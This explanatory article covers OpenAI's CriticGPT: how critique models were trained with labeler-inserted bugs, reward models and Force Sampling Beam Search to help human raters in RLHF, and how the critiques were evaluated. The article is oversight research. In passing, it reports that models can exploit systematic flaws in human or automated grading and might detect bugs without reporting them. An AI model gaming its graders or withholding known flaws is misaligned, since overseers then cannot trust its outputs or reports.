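# CriticGPT and Model-Written Critiques in Human Labeling

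## What critique models are and why labelers might need them

A critique model, or critic, is a language model that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique, quoting parts of the answer and stating what is wrong with each. (In reinforcement learning, "critic" has an older, unrelated meaning, the part of a training algorithm that estimates future reward.) OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*, published on June 27, 2024, announced CriticGPT, a critic trained from GPT-4 to catch errors in ChatGPT's code. It reported that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, and that OpenAI had begun work on bringing such models into the labeling process behind ChatGPT.

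Labelers, whom OpenAI also calls "AI trainers" or contractors, are paid to read ChatGPT's answers and rate them against each other. OpenAI then trains its models toward the answers that labelers prefer, so a bug they overlook can become more common in the next model's answers. This risk is the main reason for using critique models.

### How a comparison becomes a reward

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which starts from a model that can already follow instructions and goes roughly like this:

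1. Developers sample several answers to the same prompt from the model.
2. Labelers compare the answers and record which they prefer.
3. Developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. This is usually another copy of the language model, altered so that it outputs one number for any answer, higher for answers that labelers would probably like.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that answers with high scores become more likely.

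Step 3 usually relies on a simple formula, the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give A 50%, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula does not include whether the code works, so if the labelers' choices do not reflect a flaw, the reward model has no other way to learn about it, and step 4 still optimizes against the scores.

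This assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one, which is often true. A person who could not write a sorting function can still run one and see whether the list comes out in order. But OpenAI argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's mistakes become more subtle as the model improves, and that a quick check does not reveal subtle mistakes in working code.

### A bug that looks like good code

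OpenAI illustrated this with the small task of writing a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". The task comes from a security experiment in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave this and other problems to 47 people, mostly students, and provided 33 of them with an AI assistant.

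ChatGPT's answer to the task is tidy and has a comment above each step. It first turns the requested path into an absolute one with Python's `abspath()`, which also cleans up any ".." (the notation for "go up one directory"). Then it tests whether the result begins with the text "/safedir", using `startswith()`. If not, it raises an error. The trouble is that `startswith()` compares characters and has no notion of where one directory name ends. The check gives the right result for the paths a reviewer would probably try first, and the wrong result for two others:

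| Requested path | Path after `abspath()` | ChatGPT's code | Correct behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/notes.txt` | unchanged | opens | open |
| `/etc/passwd` | unchanged | refuses | refuse |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | refuses | refuse |
| `/safedir2/salaries.txt` | unchanged | opens | refuse |
| `/safedir/shortcut/passwd`, where `shortcut` is a link to `/etc` | unchanged | opens | refuse |

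In the fourth row, "/safedir2" is a separate directory next to "/safedir", and its name begins with the same eight characters. In the last row, the permitted directory contains a symbolic link, an entry that points to another location.

Experienced programmers make this mistake too. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability* documents an automated rule that searches Java code for the sibling-directory version of it. NIST's *CVE-2026-35397 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes the same flaw in Jupyter Server, which is widely used to run programming notebooks. On a shared machine, a person with the directory "user1" could read, change and delete the files of "user10" through "user19".

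Suppose ChatGPT's answer is used in RLHF, and a labeler compares it with a terser answer whose check is correct. The labeler tries the first three paths, finds that both functions handle them correctly, and prefers ChatGPT's for its helpful comments. If 70 labelers in 100 would choose the same way (an invented figure), the fitted scores put the flawed answer about 0.85 points ahead, and training makes answers like it more likely. Now suppose each labeler first reads a one-sentence note about "/safedir2", and only 20 in 100 still prefer the flawed answer. The correct answer then leads by about 1.4 points, and training favors answers like it instead.

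Bugs that labelers miss at random do less harm than bugs they all miss for the same reason. One labeler's careless slip will mostly average out among thousands of comparisons, but when nearly everyone overlooks a flaw because the code looks professional, strong optimization will steer the model toward that flaw. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind the OpenAI announcement, gives this as a reason for concern about RLHF in general, since training models hard on human evaluations with systematic flaws could make them behave dangerously.

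Perry and colleagues give some indication of how often people would miss this bug. Only 12% of participants with an AI assistant wrote a secure function for the "/safedir" task, compared with 29% of those without one. The assistant's code often checked only whether the path started with "/safedir". On this task, participants with insecure solutions also reported much more trust in the assistant than those with secure ones (an average rating of 4.0 against 1.5). I would not rely on the percentages, since each represents about four people, and writing code is a different task from rating it.

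Automated tests can partly replace human judgment. Lambert describes how developers now also train models with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, and how RLHF has become one part of a longer process. But a test suite covers only the cases its author thought of, so ChatGPT's function would pass a suite that contained only the first three rows of the table.

### What the critic wrote

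CriticGPT's critique of this answer quotes the line with `startswith()` and calls the check insecure because users "could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly." It recommends another Python function, `commonpath()`, "or a more robust method". A labeler who had never thought about sibling directories could read this, try "/safedir2", and confirm the problem in a minute.

The critique identifies both problems correctly, but its proposed fix solves only one. According to the Python documentation's *os.path* page, `commonpath()` compares whole directory names, so it fixes the "/safedir2" problem. It doesn't protect against symbolic links if the paths come from `abspath()`. The programmer would need `realpath()`, which follows those links. On the scale that Perry and colleagues used, the repaired function would still count as only "partially secure". This matters less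 to a labeler, who has to rate the answer and not fix it, than it would to a programmer.

The same critique also includes weaker comments. One objects that the function opens files only for reading, and warns of "unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of the other issues in this sample. The read-only comment is at best a nitpick, a complaint that is true but too minor to be useful.

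A hallucinated bug, a problem that the critique reports but that does not exist, is worse. On the form labelers used to rate critiques, the term is "fake problem". McAleese and colleagues print a critique of an encryption function and note that at least one of its comments is a hallucination. One comment is that the code discards the authentication tag, the data used to detect tampering. Perry and colleagues treat that as a genuine flaw, so the likely hallucination is the other specific complaint, about the name under which the code imports its encryption library. Both comments are worded with equal confidence, and a labeler without some knowledge of Python's encryption libraries would have a hard time telling which one is real.

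Two standard measures of a critique are precision, the share of its reported problems that are real, and recall, the share of real problems that it reports. If a program has four bugs and a critique lists five problems, three of them real, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. Raising one tends to lower the other, because a longer list is more likely to include any given bug but also more likely to include a problem that isn't real.

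Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in an ordinary program. As substitutes, McAleese and colleagues asked labelers whether a critique caught one particular bug that the researchers already knew about, and whether it was comprehensive, meaning that it left out no clear and severe problem. To answer the second question, labelers have to notice what the critique missed, and their ability to do that is in doubt.

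### Three jobs for a critic

Helping labelers in this way is part of a research area called scalable oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite two common definitions. The older one, from 2016, is about making good use of limited human oversight in training. The other, from 2022, is about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The "/safedir" bug fits the first definition better, because an expert with enough time would find it, but labelers are not always experts and do not always have the time. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained models to write critiques for human evaluators, and CriticGPT later applied the idea to real ChatGPT data.

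However, a critic can do at least three different jobs, which discussions of "AI checking AI" often conflate. OpenAI's 2024 announcement covered only one of them.

In the use OpenAI announced, a labeler reads the critic's comments, decides which to keep, and gives the rating that goes into training. The labeler can discard a false alarm, though checking it takes some time. But if a false alarm persuades the labeler, the error enters the training data as a human judgment. OpenAI admitted in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems.

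A critic can also replace the labeler, acting as an automated grader that scores outputs during training. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who work on OpenAI's code reviewer, consider it acceptable for such graders to be over-sensitive, because the aim during training is to catch as many potential mistakes as possible. Nobody has to read the false alarms. But the model being trained may learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, such as overly cautious code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the general tradeoff between human labels, which are expensive, and machine labels, which can be brittle or exploitable.

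The remaining job is code review for the people who use the code. Here the critic comments on a proposed change to a software project, and a developer decides what to do about it. No training need follow at all. Trębacz and colleagues put precision first in this setting, since developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They express the value of showing a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

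Suppose a real bug would take up an hour of the developer's time later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equal to ten minutes of lost time. The comment is then worth showing if it has at least about a 21% chance of being right. A style comment that would save four minutes is not worth showing even if it is certainly correct. So a reviewer for developers should withhold many correct comments that a grader used in training could usefully count.

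Because the downsides differ so much between jobs, evidence about one does not readily apply to another. A company may use AI to review all its code but give its labelers no critiques, or it may have stopped giving them critiques because automated graders took over the work. Good results in code review would also not show whether a labeler, who did not write the code and may not know the library, can tell a real bug from an invented one.

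OpenAI's 2024 announcement raises two questions. The first is whether critics were adopted in labeling. Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, but this is weak evidence because the labs publish little about how they label data. The second is how accuracy changed when people and critics worked together, including whether the teams missed real errors or reported nonexistent ones.

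## How CriticGPT was trained

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with the same RLHF recipe used for ChatGPT, except that labelers compared critiques of code instead of answers. They also had labelers insert bugs into much of the code before the comparisons, so that the labelers knew at least one thing a good critique should mention. After training, they added a search procedure that built each critique from many samples, with a setting that controlled how many complaints it contained.

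The researchers started with ChatGPT's answers to questions in OpenAI's RLHF data. They kept an answer if at least half of its lines were Python, then took the largest block of code and discarded the surrounding text. The labelers came from the same pool that rated answers for ChatGPT, and their median self-reported experience with Python was five years.

### Inserting bugs

Jan Leike, the last author of the CriticGPT paper, had earlier argued for planting errors to measure whether AI assistance helps people judge AI work. Leike explained in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that a good test task should come from real use, be too hard for people to judge unaided, and have a known right answer. The last two requirements conflict, because people usually don't know the right answer to a task they can't judge. Leike proposed taking a real answer and deliberately making it worse, an idea he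 credited to the researcher William Saunders. The experimenter then knows of at least one flaw for certain.

McAleese and colleagues, who call this step "tampering", used it to produce training data as well as tests. A labeler did roughly the following:

1. Edit ChatGPT's code to introduce a subtle bug.
2. Write a comment describing the bug, as if the labeler had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
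3. Ask a current critic for three critiques of the edited code, and check that at least one of them misses the bug. If all three catch it, try a trickier bug.
4. Submit the code and go on to rank critiques of it.

The paper illustrates this with a request for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's code returns `[ [] for _ in range(n) ]`, which creates a new empty list n times. The labeler changes this to `[ [] ] * n`, which is shorter and looks like something an experienced programmer might write. But multiplying a list repeats references to its items instead of copying them, so the function now returns a list containing the same empty list n times. According to Python's documentation, this "often haunts new Python programmers".

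| What the user does, with n = 3 | Original code | Code with the inserted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Print the result | three empty lists | three empty lists |
| Count the inner lists | 3 | 3 |
| Replace the first inner list with a new one | only the first changes | only the first changes |
| Append "a" to the first inner list | only the first contains "a" | all three contain "a" |

A reviewer who runs the function will see nothing wrong in the output, and an automated test that expects three empty lists will pass. The problem appears only when someone starts to fill the lists. In the illustration, the labeler comments that the code makes several references to one list, so an edit to one affects them all. The model's critique is only that the function's name, `n_lists`, is not very descriptive. Because the model missed the bug, the labeler can submit it.

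The three-sample check mainly removes bugs that the critic catches almost every time. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the bug passes the check with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 88% of the time. One that it catches 90% of the time passes 27% of the time, and one that it catches 99% of the time passes 3% of the time. The check seems about right for training, which needs bugs that some critiques catch and others miss.

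McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the research team. They also twice updated the critic that labelers tested against during the collection. Labelers aimed many of the bugs at ordinary ChatGPT, prompted to write critiques, and many others at an early version of CriticGPT. There was good reason to make the task harder, since Leike had acknowledged, when presenting results from OpenAI's earlier work on critiques of summaries, that people had sometimes planted flaws that were not difficult to find.

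An audience member at the same talk raised a different worry, that a model might learn to recognize the edit instead of the flaw. Perhaps people write code in a slightly different style from ChatGPT, and a critic could score well by criticizing any line that looks human. To check for this, McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators, models that read a piece of code and predict whether a labeler had tampered with it. Small discriminators did poorly, and larger ones did steadily better. This makes a trivial giveaway unlikely, but it doesn't establish whether the larger models were detecting bugs or edits, since both would improve their scores. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring, because it means the critics can't have relied entirely on the same cues as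 the discriminator.

That result cast doubt on another use for discriminators. In Filan's (2023) interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike described comparing how often a model can tell good code from flawed code with how often it points out the flaw when asked for a critique. A large gap would be worrying because it would suggest that the model can detect problems it does not report. But the comparison assumes that discriminator training brings out nearly everything the model can detect. Since critics often succeeded where the discriminator failed, McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that discriminator training does not do this, and left the question to future work.

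### Why not use ChatGPT's own mistakes?

Paying people to break code is a roundabout way to get buggy code, given that ChatGPT already produced plenty. McAleese and colleagues give four reasons for not simply collecting critiques of unmodified answers:

- Style influences which critique people prefer, so preferences may make a critic look better than it is.
- Labelers may be unable to check a critique's more obscure claims, such as the one about the name of an encryption library in the previous section.
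- Labelers may not notice an important problem that a critique leaves out.
- Many answers have no severe problem, so critiques of them teach the critic little about finding one.

The `n_lists` example shows how a known bug helps labelers compare critiques. Suppose one critique suggests a better function name, another asks for a check that n is positive, and a third says that the inner lists are all the same object. A labeler who doesn't know this Python behavior might well choose the second, which sounds careful and is easy to confirm. The labeler who inserted the bug only has to look for the critique that mentions it. Raters agreed with each other more when they had a known bug as a reference, and critics trained without inserted bugs performed much worse in automated tests.

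However, a known bug is far more useful for judging what a critique missed than what it invented. The labeler's note about shared lists doesn't help decide whether a complaint about another line is true, and it doesn't cover errors that were already in the code. For example, the paper's illustration includes a function called `reverse_list` that, as printed, returns the list without its last item instead of reversing it. A critique that pointed this out would deserve credit but would get it only if the labeler also noticed the mistake.

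The inserted bugs were also more severe on average than the naturally occurring bugs in the study, and harder for people to find. A critic trained mostly on them will learn the kinds of bugs labelers like to insert. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT, when used without the search procedure, tended to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. They suggested training models to insert bugs instead, which might produce errors closer to ChatGPT's usual ones. Leike had said in 2023 that this was the eventual aim, but he cautioned that an assistant might be good at recognizing flaws a model plants on request, which isn't the skill anyone wants to measure.

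Researchers have since tried several versions of this:

- *SPC* (2025) trained a "sneaky generator" to turn correct steps of reasoning into incorrect ones, using five common types of error. An automatic check confirms that a step really has become wrong before the critic sees it. This does for reasoning what CriticGPT's labelers did by hand for code.
- *BugPilot* (2025) compared bugs that coding agents made by accident, while working on realistic development tasks, with bugs that models inserted on purpose. The accidental bugs gave 2% better performance with half as many training examples. The models in this study were learning to fix bugs and not to write critiques, but the result supports the concern about artificial errors.
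- *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) dispensed with both the labelers and the ranking. A program made one small change to correct solutions of simple Python problems, for instance swapping a comparison or shifting a number by one, and kept the 7,358 versions that failed a test. The model earned a reward by giving an input on which the broken function behaved differently from the correct one.

The last approach removes the problem of invented bugs, because a false complaint gets no reward. But it requires a correct solution to compare against. The requests people send to ChatGPT don't come with one, which is why OpenAI needed human rankings.

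### The ranking task

After inserting a bug, the labeler saw four critiques of the modified code. Three came from models. The other, which McAleese and colleagues call the "gold critique", consisted of the labeler's own description of the bug. It guaranteed that at least one of the four mentioned the bug, even if it was too subtle for any of the models. Labelers then filled in a form, rating each critique from 1 to 7:

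| Question about the critique | 1 | 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it point out the known bug? | definitely missed | definitely included |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problem? | problems missing | all problems mentioned |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | no | yes |
| Does it contain a fake problem? | no | yes |
| How concise is it? | very wordy | very concise |
| How good is it overall, next to the others? | the worst | the best |

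For every question but the last, a 4 meant that the labeler was unsure. If the code had several inserted bugs, labelers answered the question about the known bug separately for each one.

Only the overall rating went into the reward model's target. The other questions let the researchers measure particular qualities, and presumably also made labelers think about them before giving a final grade. So a fake problem counted against a critique only as far as it lowered the labeler's overall rating. McAleese and colleagues describe a choice between a critique that identifies a serious bug but also makes a false claim and one that makes two minor complaints that are both true. Labelers had instructions to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. These qualities conflict in such cases, and CriticGPT's balance between them came partly from how labelers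 made thousands of these choices.

Labelers also had to explain their ratings in writing. More experienced people reviewed a random sample of tasks, a median of 14% per labeler. Labelers could ask questions in a Slack channel. These checks would probably catch someone who was careless or had misunderstood the form, but they would be less effective against a bias that the reviewers shared.

Labelers were biased toward their own bug descriptions, rating them more highly than independent raters did, although they sometimes preferred a model's critique. This bias is a drawback of having the same person insert the bug and rank the critiques, but that person also understands the bug best.

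The paper reports the size of the dataset in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. It gives totals and averages, and dividing one by the other yields approximate counts:

| | Code with inserted bugs | Unmodified code |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | about 7,300 | about 5,700 |
| Critiques by models | about 21,900 | about 23,100 |
| Critiques by labelers | about 7,300 | none |
| Average length of the code | 396 tokens | 313 tokens |
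| Average length of a model's critique | 310 tokens | 226 tokens |
| Average length of a labeler's critique | 126 tokens | – |

The counts fit the procedure, with three model critiques and one human critique for each modified answer, and about four model critiques for each unmodified one. They fit less well with the paper's statement that the "large majority" of the training data came from tampering, since by this count only about 56% of the tasks did. The pieces of code were short. Even among the modified answers, only one in twenty was longer than 660 tokens, or perhaps two pages.

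A ranking of four critiques contains six pairs, so 13,000 tasks give about 78,000 comparisons. The number of tasks is a better guide to the size of CriticGPT's dataset, though, because the pairs contain less independent information than their number suggests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes ChatGPT's predecessor InstructGPT, reports that comparisons from the same task are so closely related that a reward model overfitted, or started to memorize its examples, after a single pass through them in shuffled order.

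### The reward model and PPO

CriticGPT's reward model scores a critique of an answer instead of the answer itself. Its task is harder than the labelers' because they ranked critiques using a description of the bug, while the trained reward model must also score critiques of new code that has no such description. It therefore has to learn from the examples what a correct complaint looks like. If it can't determine whether a complaint is true, it can score the complaint only on its wording and general plausibility.

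McAleese and colleagues trained it on all their critique comparisons, plus as much of ChatGPT's ordinary comparison data as their computing budget allowed. They adjusted the mixture to get the best results on critiques they had set aside.

They then trained the critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, the model writes many outputs, and the algorithm makes those that score better than expected more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one update. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the basic idea as ordinary language-model training with each response weighted by its reward.

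The risk is that the critic will find critiques that the reward model scores too highly. InstructGPT's developers reduced this risk by subtracting a penalty when the model drifted from its starting point, and this has become a common part of the recipe. In simplified form, the quantity to maximize is

reward-model score − η × ln(p_now / p_start)

where p_now is the probability that the model being trained would write this text, p_start is the probability that the original model would have written it, and η sets the strength of the penalty. With η at 0.1, a critique that has become ten times more likely loses about 0.23 points. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives one purpose of the penalty as keeping the outputs close to the kind of text that the reward model saw during its own training. McAleese and colleagues say that they followed a pipeline similar to ChatGPT's,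 but do not give the strength of any such penalty for CriticGPT.

OpenAI kept CriticGPT's training pipeline similar to ChatGPT's to find out how much the critique training itself contributed. Both models started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one stage of training, and so did their reward models. CriticGPT then received less fine-tuning compute than ChatGPT. During PPO, OpenAI trained it only on critique requests from the dataset used to train its reward model.

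Sharing a checkpoint makes for a cleaner experiment, but it also means that the critic and ChatGPT were trained on the same text about Python. If ChatGPT makes a mistake because that text had little or incorrect information about a library, the critic may miss the mistake for the same reason. Critique training can teach the model to check more carefully and report what it finds, but it is less likely to supply facts missing from the earlier training.

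### Force Sampling Beam Search

A critic trained this way can simply write a critique from beginning to end. For most of their results, though, McAleese and colleagues added a step called Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), which produced longer, more thorough critiques and let them choose the length.

The simplest way to use a reward model after training is to generate several complete outputs and keep the one with the best score. Beam search instead keeps a few of the most promising partial outputs, extends each in several ways, and repeats. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) surveys many such methods, most of which use the reward model to choose between steps of reasoning. In FSBS, each step adds one or more comments to a critique.

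The "force" part relies on the critic's format, in which each comment follows a quotation from the code. The paper calls this quotation a highlight, and it always begins with the same mark. When the program inserts that mark, the critic has to continue by quoting something and commenting on it. The search runs for d = 4 rounds, drawing n = 4 samples at a time and keeping k = 2.

1. The program starts a highlight, and the critic completes the critique in four different ways.
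2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program reopens each survivor. It removes the marker that ends the text, along with any last paragraph that has no highlight, and starts a new highlight. The critic continues each survivor in four different ways, which gives eight new critiques.
4. The program scores these eight, keeps two, and extends them again, until there have been four rounds in all.
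5. The program looks back over the critiques from every round and picks the one with the highest total of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, so the final choice is among 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28. The removal in step 3 is needed because CriticGPT tends to end its critiques with a concluding remark. For example, its critique of the "/safedir" function ends with the statement that "these issues must be addressed", and another criticism after that would read oddly.

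The search selects critiques using only their reward model scores, and the length modifier is not applied until step 5. Short critiques from the first round remain candidates until the end, so adding rounds does not necessarily produce a longer result.

Here is an invented example, again using the "/safedir" function. Suppose that three of the 28 critiques are the serious contenders:

- Critique A has one highlight, about the insecure `startswith()` check. Its score is 1.8.
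- Critique B has two highlights. It adds that the function prints a message and returns nothing when a file is missing, which could confuse the program that called it. Its score is 1.6.
- Critique C has four highlights. It adds a nitpick about read-only access and a claim about the error handling that is false. Its score is 0.9.

| Length modifier | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Chosen |
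|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | A |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | B |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | C |

The modifier sets the largest drop in reward-model score that the search accepts for each additional highlight. B scores 0.2 points lower than A but has one more highlight, so B wins once the modifier is above 0.2. C scores 0.7 points lower than B but has two more highlights, a drop of 0.35 per highlight, so C wins above 0.35. OpenAI could therefore give labelers shorter or longer critiques by changing this one number, without retraining the critic or the reward model.

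McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, in which CriticGPT averaged two, three, four and five highlights. Unless they say otherwise, "CriticGPT" in their paper means the version averaging four. They measured the tradeoff between thoroughness and false claims across the settings, but did not know which setting would be best for labelers.

The modifier rewards a highlight even if the comment below it is false, so only the reward model's score can penalize false comments. If the reward model scores an invented bug as if it were real, the search will tend to make the problem worse, because picking the best of 28 critiques also favors those whose scores are too high by mistake. The program also opens every critique with a highlight, so the critic has to comment even when the code is correct, and a labeler would still have at least one comment to check.

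## Blind tests of the critic working alone

In blind comparisons, labelers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time when the code contained inserted bugs, and about 63% of the time when the bugs were ChatGPT's own. The difference is probably due as much to how the researchers obtained the bugs as to how good the critic was.

### Comparing critiques

McAleese and colleagues showed labelers four critiques of the same code side by side, without telling them which came from a person and which from a model. Labelers rated each critique from 1 to 7 on the form used in training. They could also read a description of the known bug, written by the person who had inserted it or first noticed it. Nobody rated their own critiques, which removed a bias present in the training data.

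The researchers used only the order of the ratings within each group of four. If one critique got a 2 for comprehensiveness and another got a 1, the one with the 2 won that comparison. A tie counted as half a win for each. Using only the order helps because one labeler's 5 may be another's 3, but both may still rank the critiques the same way. However, a win rate is relative, so a bad critique can win against a worse one.

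The paper converts these win rates into Elo scores, a scale best known from chess. If critiques from sources A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that a labeler prefers A's critique is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means a 64% win rate, 200 means 76%, and 300 means 85%. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula from reward modeling in different units, with one reward-model point equal to about 174 Elo points.

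### Inserted bugs and detected bugs

The researchers used two collections of code with known bugs, neither of which is a random sample of the bugs in ChatGPT's code:

| | Inserted bugs | Detected bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the error | a labeler, on purpose | ChatGPT, by accident |
| How the researchers knew of it | the labeler recorded it | an earlier labeler gave the answer a low score and described a clear problem |
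| Severity | higher on average | lower on average |
| Difficulty for people | harder | easier |
| Similarity to CriticGPT's training data | close | less close |

The detected bugs occurred naturally, but a person had already caught every one of them. The collection therefore leaves out the bugs that labelers overlook, which are the main reason for building a critic. The inserted bugs include harder cases, but they give CriticGPT an advantage because it had trained on thousands of bugs made by the same procedure. However, labelers were supposed to keep only bugs that a model had missed at least once in three tries. Bugs were not filtered this way against human reviewers, which made the test somewhat harder for models than for people.

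Good results on artificial bugs have misled researchers before. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) describes detectors that scored above 90% on tests made from injected bugs but had under 10% precision on real software. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between artificial and real bugs. Test results can also mislead when bugs are rarer in real code than in the test. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 10% of correct code. If half the test cases are buggy, 90% of its warnings are correct. If only one piece of code in a hundred is buggy, about 92% of its warnings are false.

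Artificial bugs can also be too easy. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, had 12 models review Verilog hardware designs. Each design came in two versions, one with a real bug a model had made while writing code and one with a small automatic change, such as a swapped operator. Together, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Labelers worked to make CriticGPT's inserted bugs subtle, though, and they were harder for people than the detected bugs. Results on inserted bugs could therefore make the critic look better or worse than it is.

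McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could insert more natural bugs, but such bugs need to be varied as well as realistic. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience tried to tell model-made bugs from real ones reported on GitHub, and were right only 55% of the time. But *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors a model injected into solutions were often simplistic and repetitive, with many basic arithmetic slips.

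### How often labelers preferred the critic

The paper gives these win rates for CriticGPT. The 95% intervals are approximate conversions from the published 69% ones:

| Test code | CriticGPT compared with | Win rate | 69% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs | people | over 80% | – | – |
| Detected bugs | people | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58–67% |
| Detected bugs | ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 57–69% |

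A 69% interval extends about one standard error on each side of the estimate. Over many repeated studies, about three in ten such intervals would miss the true value, compared with one in twenty 95% intervals. Readers who mistake the published ranges for 95% intervals will think the results are about twice as precise as they are. The 95% intervals also stay well above 50%, so chance is a poor explanation for the critic's lead. Neither interval accounts for unrepresentative test code or for tastes that the labelers share.

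On detected (naturally occurring) bugs, CriticGPT leads both people and ChatGPT by about 90 Elo points. If the Elo formula fits, people and ordinary ChatGPT were about equally good at critiquing this code, although given the uncertainty, either could win up to about 58% of the time. CriticGPT's lead on these bugs therefore seems to come from its extra training. On inserted bugs, labelers preferred ChatGPT's critiques to human ones, so people did poorly there partly because of the test code.

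Preference also depends on style, so it matters whether the critiques mentioned the known bug. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than people did. In one of the paper's charts, every model version tested had a catch rate between 60% and 90%.

McAleese and colleagues also compared the benefit of critique training with that of a larger model. They trained critics of many sizes, the smallest with about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute (the computation used for the initial training on text). Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs, with or without critique training. The researchers extended the trend for ordinary ChatGPT and estimated that it would need around 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT running without its search procedure.

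By that estimate, critique training would take much less compute than pretraining a larger model to get the same result. But the researchers call the estimate naive, and it extends the trend well past the largest model they tested. It also applies only to inserted bugs, where CriticGPT had an advantage because they resembled its training data. On detected bugs, the version without search was sometimes less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT.

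### The human baseline

The human critiques came from the pool of labelers who rated answers for ChatGPT, who had a median of five years' experience in Python. They took a median of about fifty minutes per critique and could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline a task, but did so only 4% of the time, usually because the task was broken or not in English.

This is much more effort than a quick look, so haste doesn't obviously explain the missed bugs. McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques and give three reasons, in order of importance: people made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the relevant library, and some of the inserted bugs were hard to find.

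Longer lists catch more bugs, so if people stopped after one or two problems, the test partly measured how much they chose to write. Telling them to list every suspected problem, or paying them a bonus for each confirmed bug, might have narrowed the gap. The researchers say some people could surely beat the models, but they compared the models with the people OpenAI employed for this work, which is the right comparison for deciding whether a critic might help those people.

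### False claims

CriticGPT's critiques contained nitpicks and hallucinated bugs much more often than human critiques did, though less often than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's rate as "still quite high". A critique could win the overall comparison despite containing a false claim if labelers thought the real problems it identified mattered more.

The form recorded whether a critique had at least one fake problem, not what fraction of its comments were false, which counts against longer critiques. Suppose every comment independently has a 10% chance of being false, whoever writes it. A critique with one comment then has a 10% chance of containing a fake problem, and one with four comments has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴). Since CriticGPT usually averaged four highlights and people wrote less, some of the difference may come from length. The results don't include the critic's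 precision per comment, which would help a labeler decide whether to trust a particular comment.

On detected bugs, CriticGPT without the search made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but also left more out. Adding the search made its critiques more comprehensive, but they contained more false claims as they got longer. The researchers also combined ordinary ChatGPT with the same search and CriticGPT's reward model. ChatGPT's critiques improved but were still less precise than CriticGPT's, so the search alone doesn't explain CriticGPT's results.

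A more serious gap is that every piece of code in the two main collections had a known bug. The tests therefore don't measure how often CriticGPT would report bugs in correct code, and its search forces it to make at least one comment. Later models have made this mistake. Mahmud tested 12 models on equal numbers of correct and buggy hardware designs. Together, they rejected correct designs 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times. The best models rejected about 2% of the correct designs, and the worst rejected 59%. If Mahmud had tested only buggy designs, the worst model would have looked excellent, because it missed fewer than 2% of the bugs.

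### How far raters agreed

Labelers agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or invented a problem. The evidence that CriticGPT catches known bugs is therefore stronger than the evidence about its false claims.

Labelers also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for code with no reference bug. In OpenAI's earlier study of critiques of summaries, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), labelers agreed on about 75% of such comparisons.

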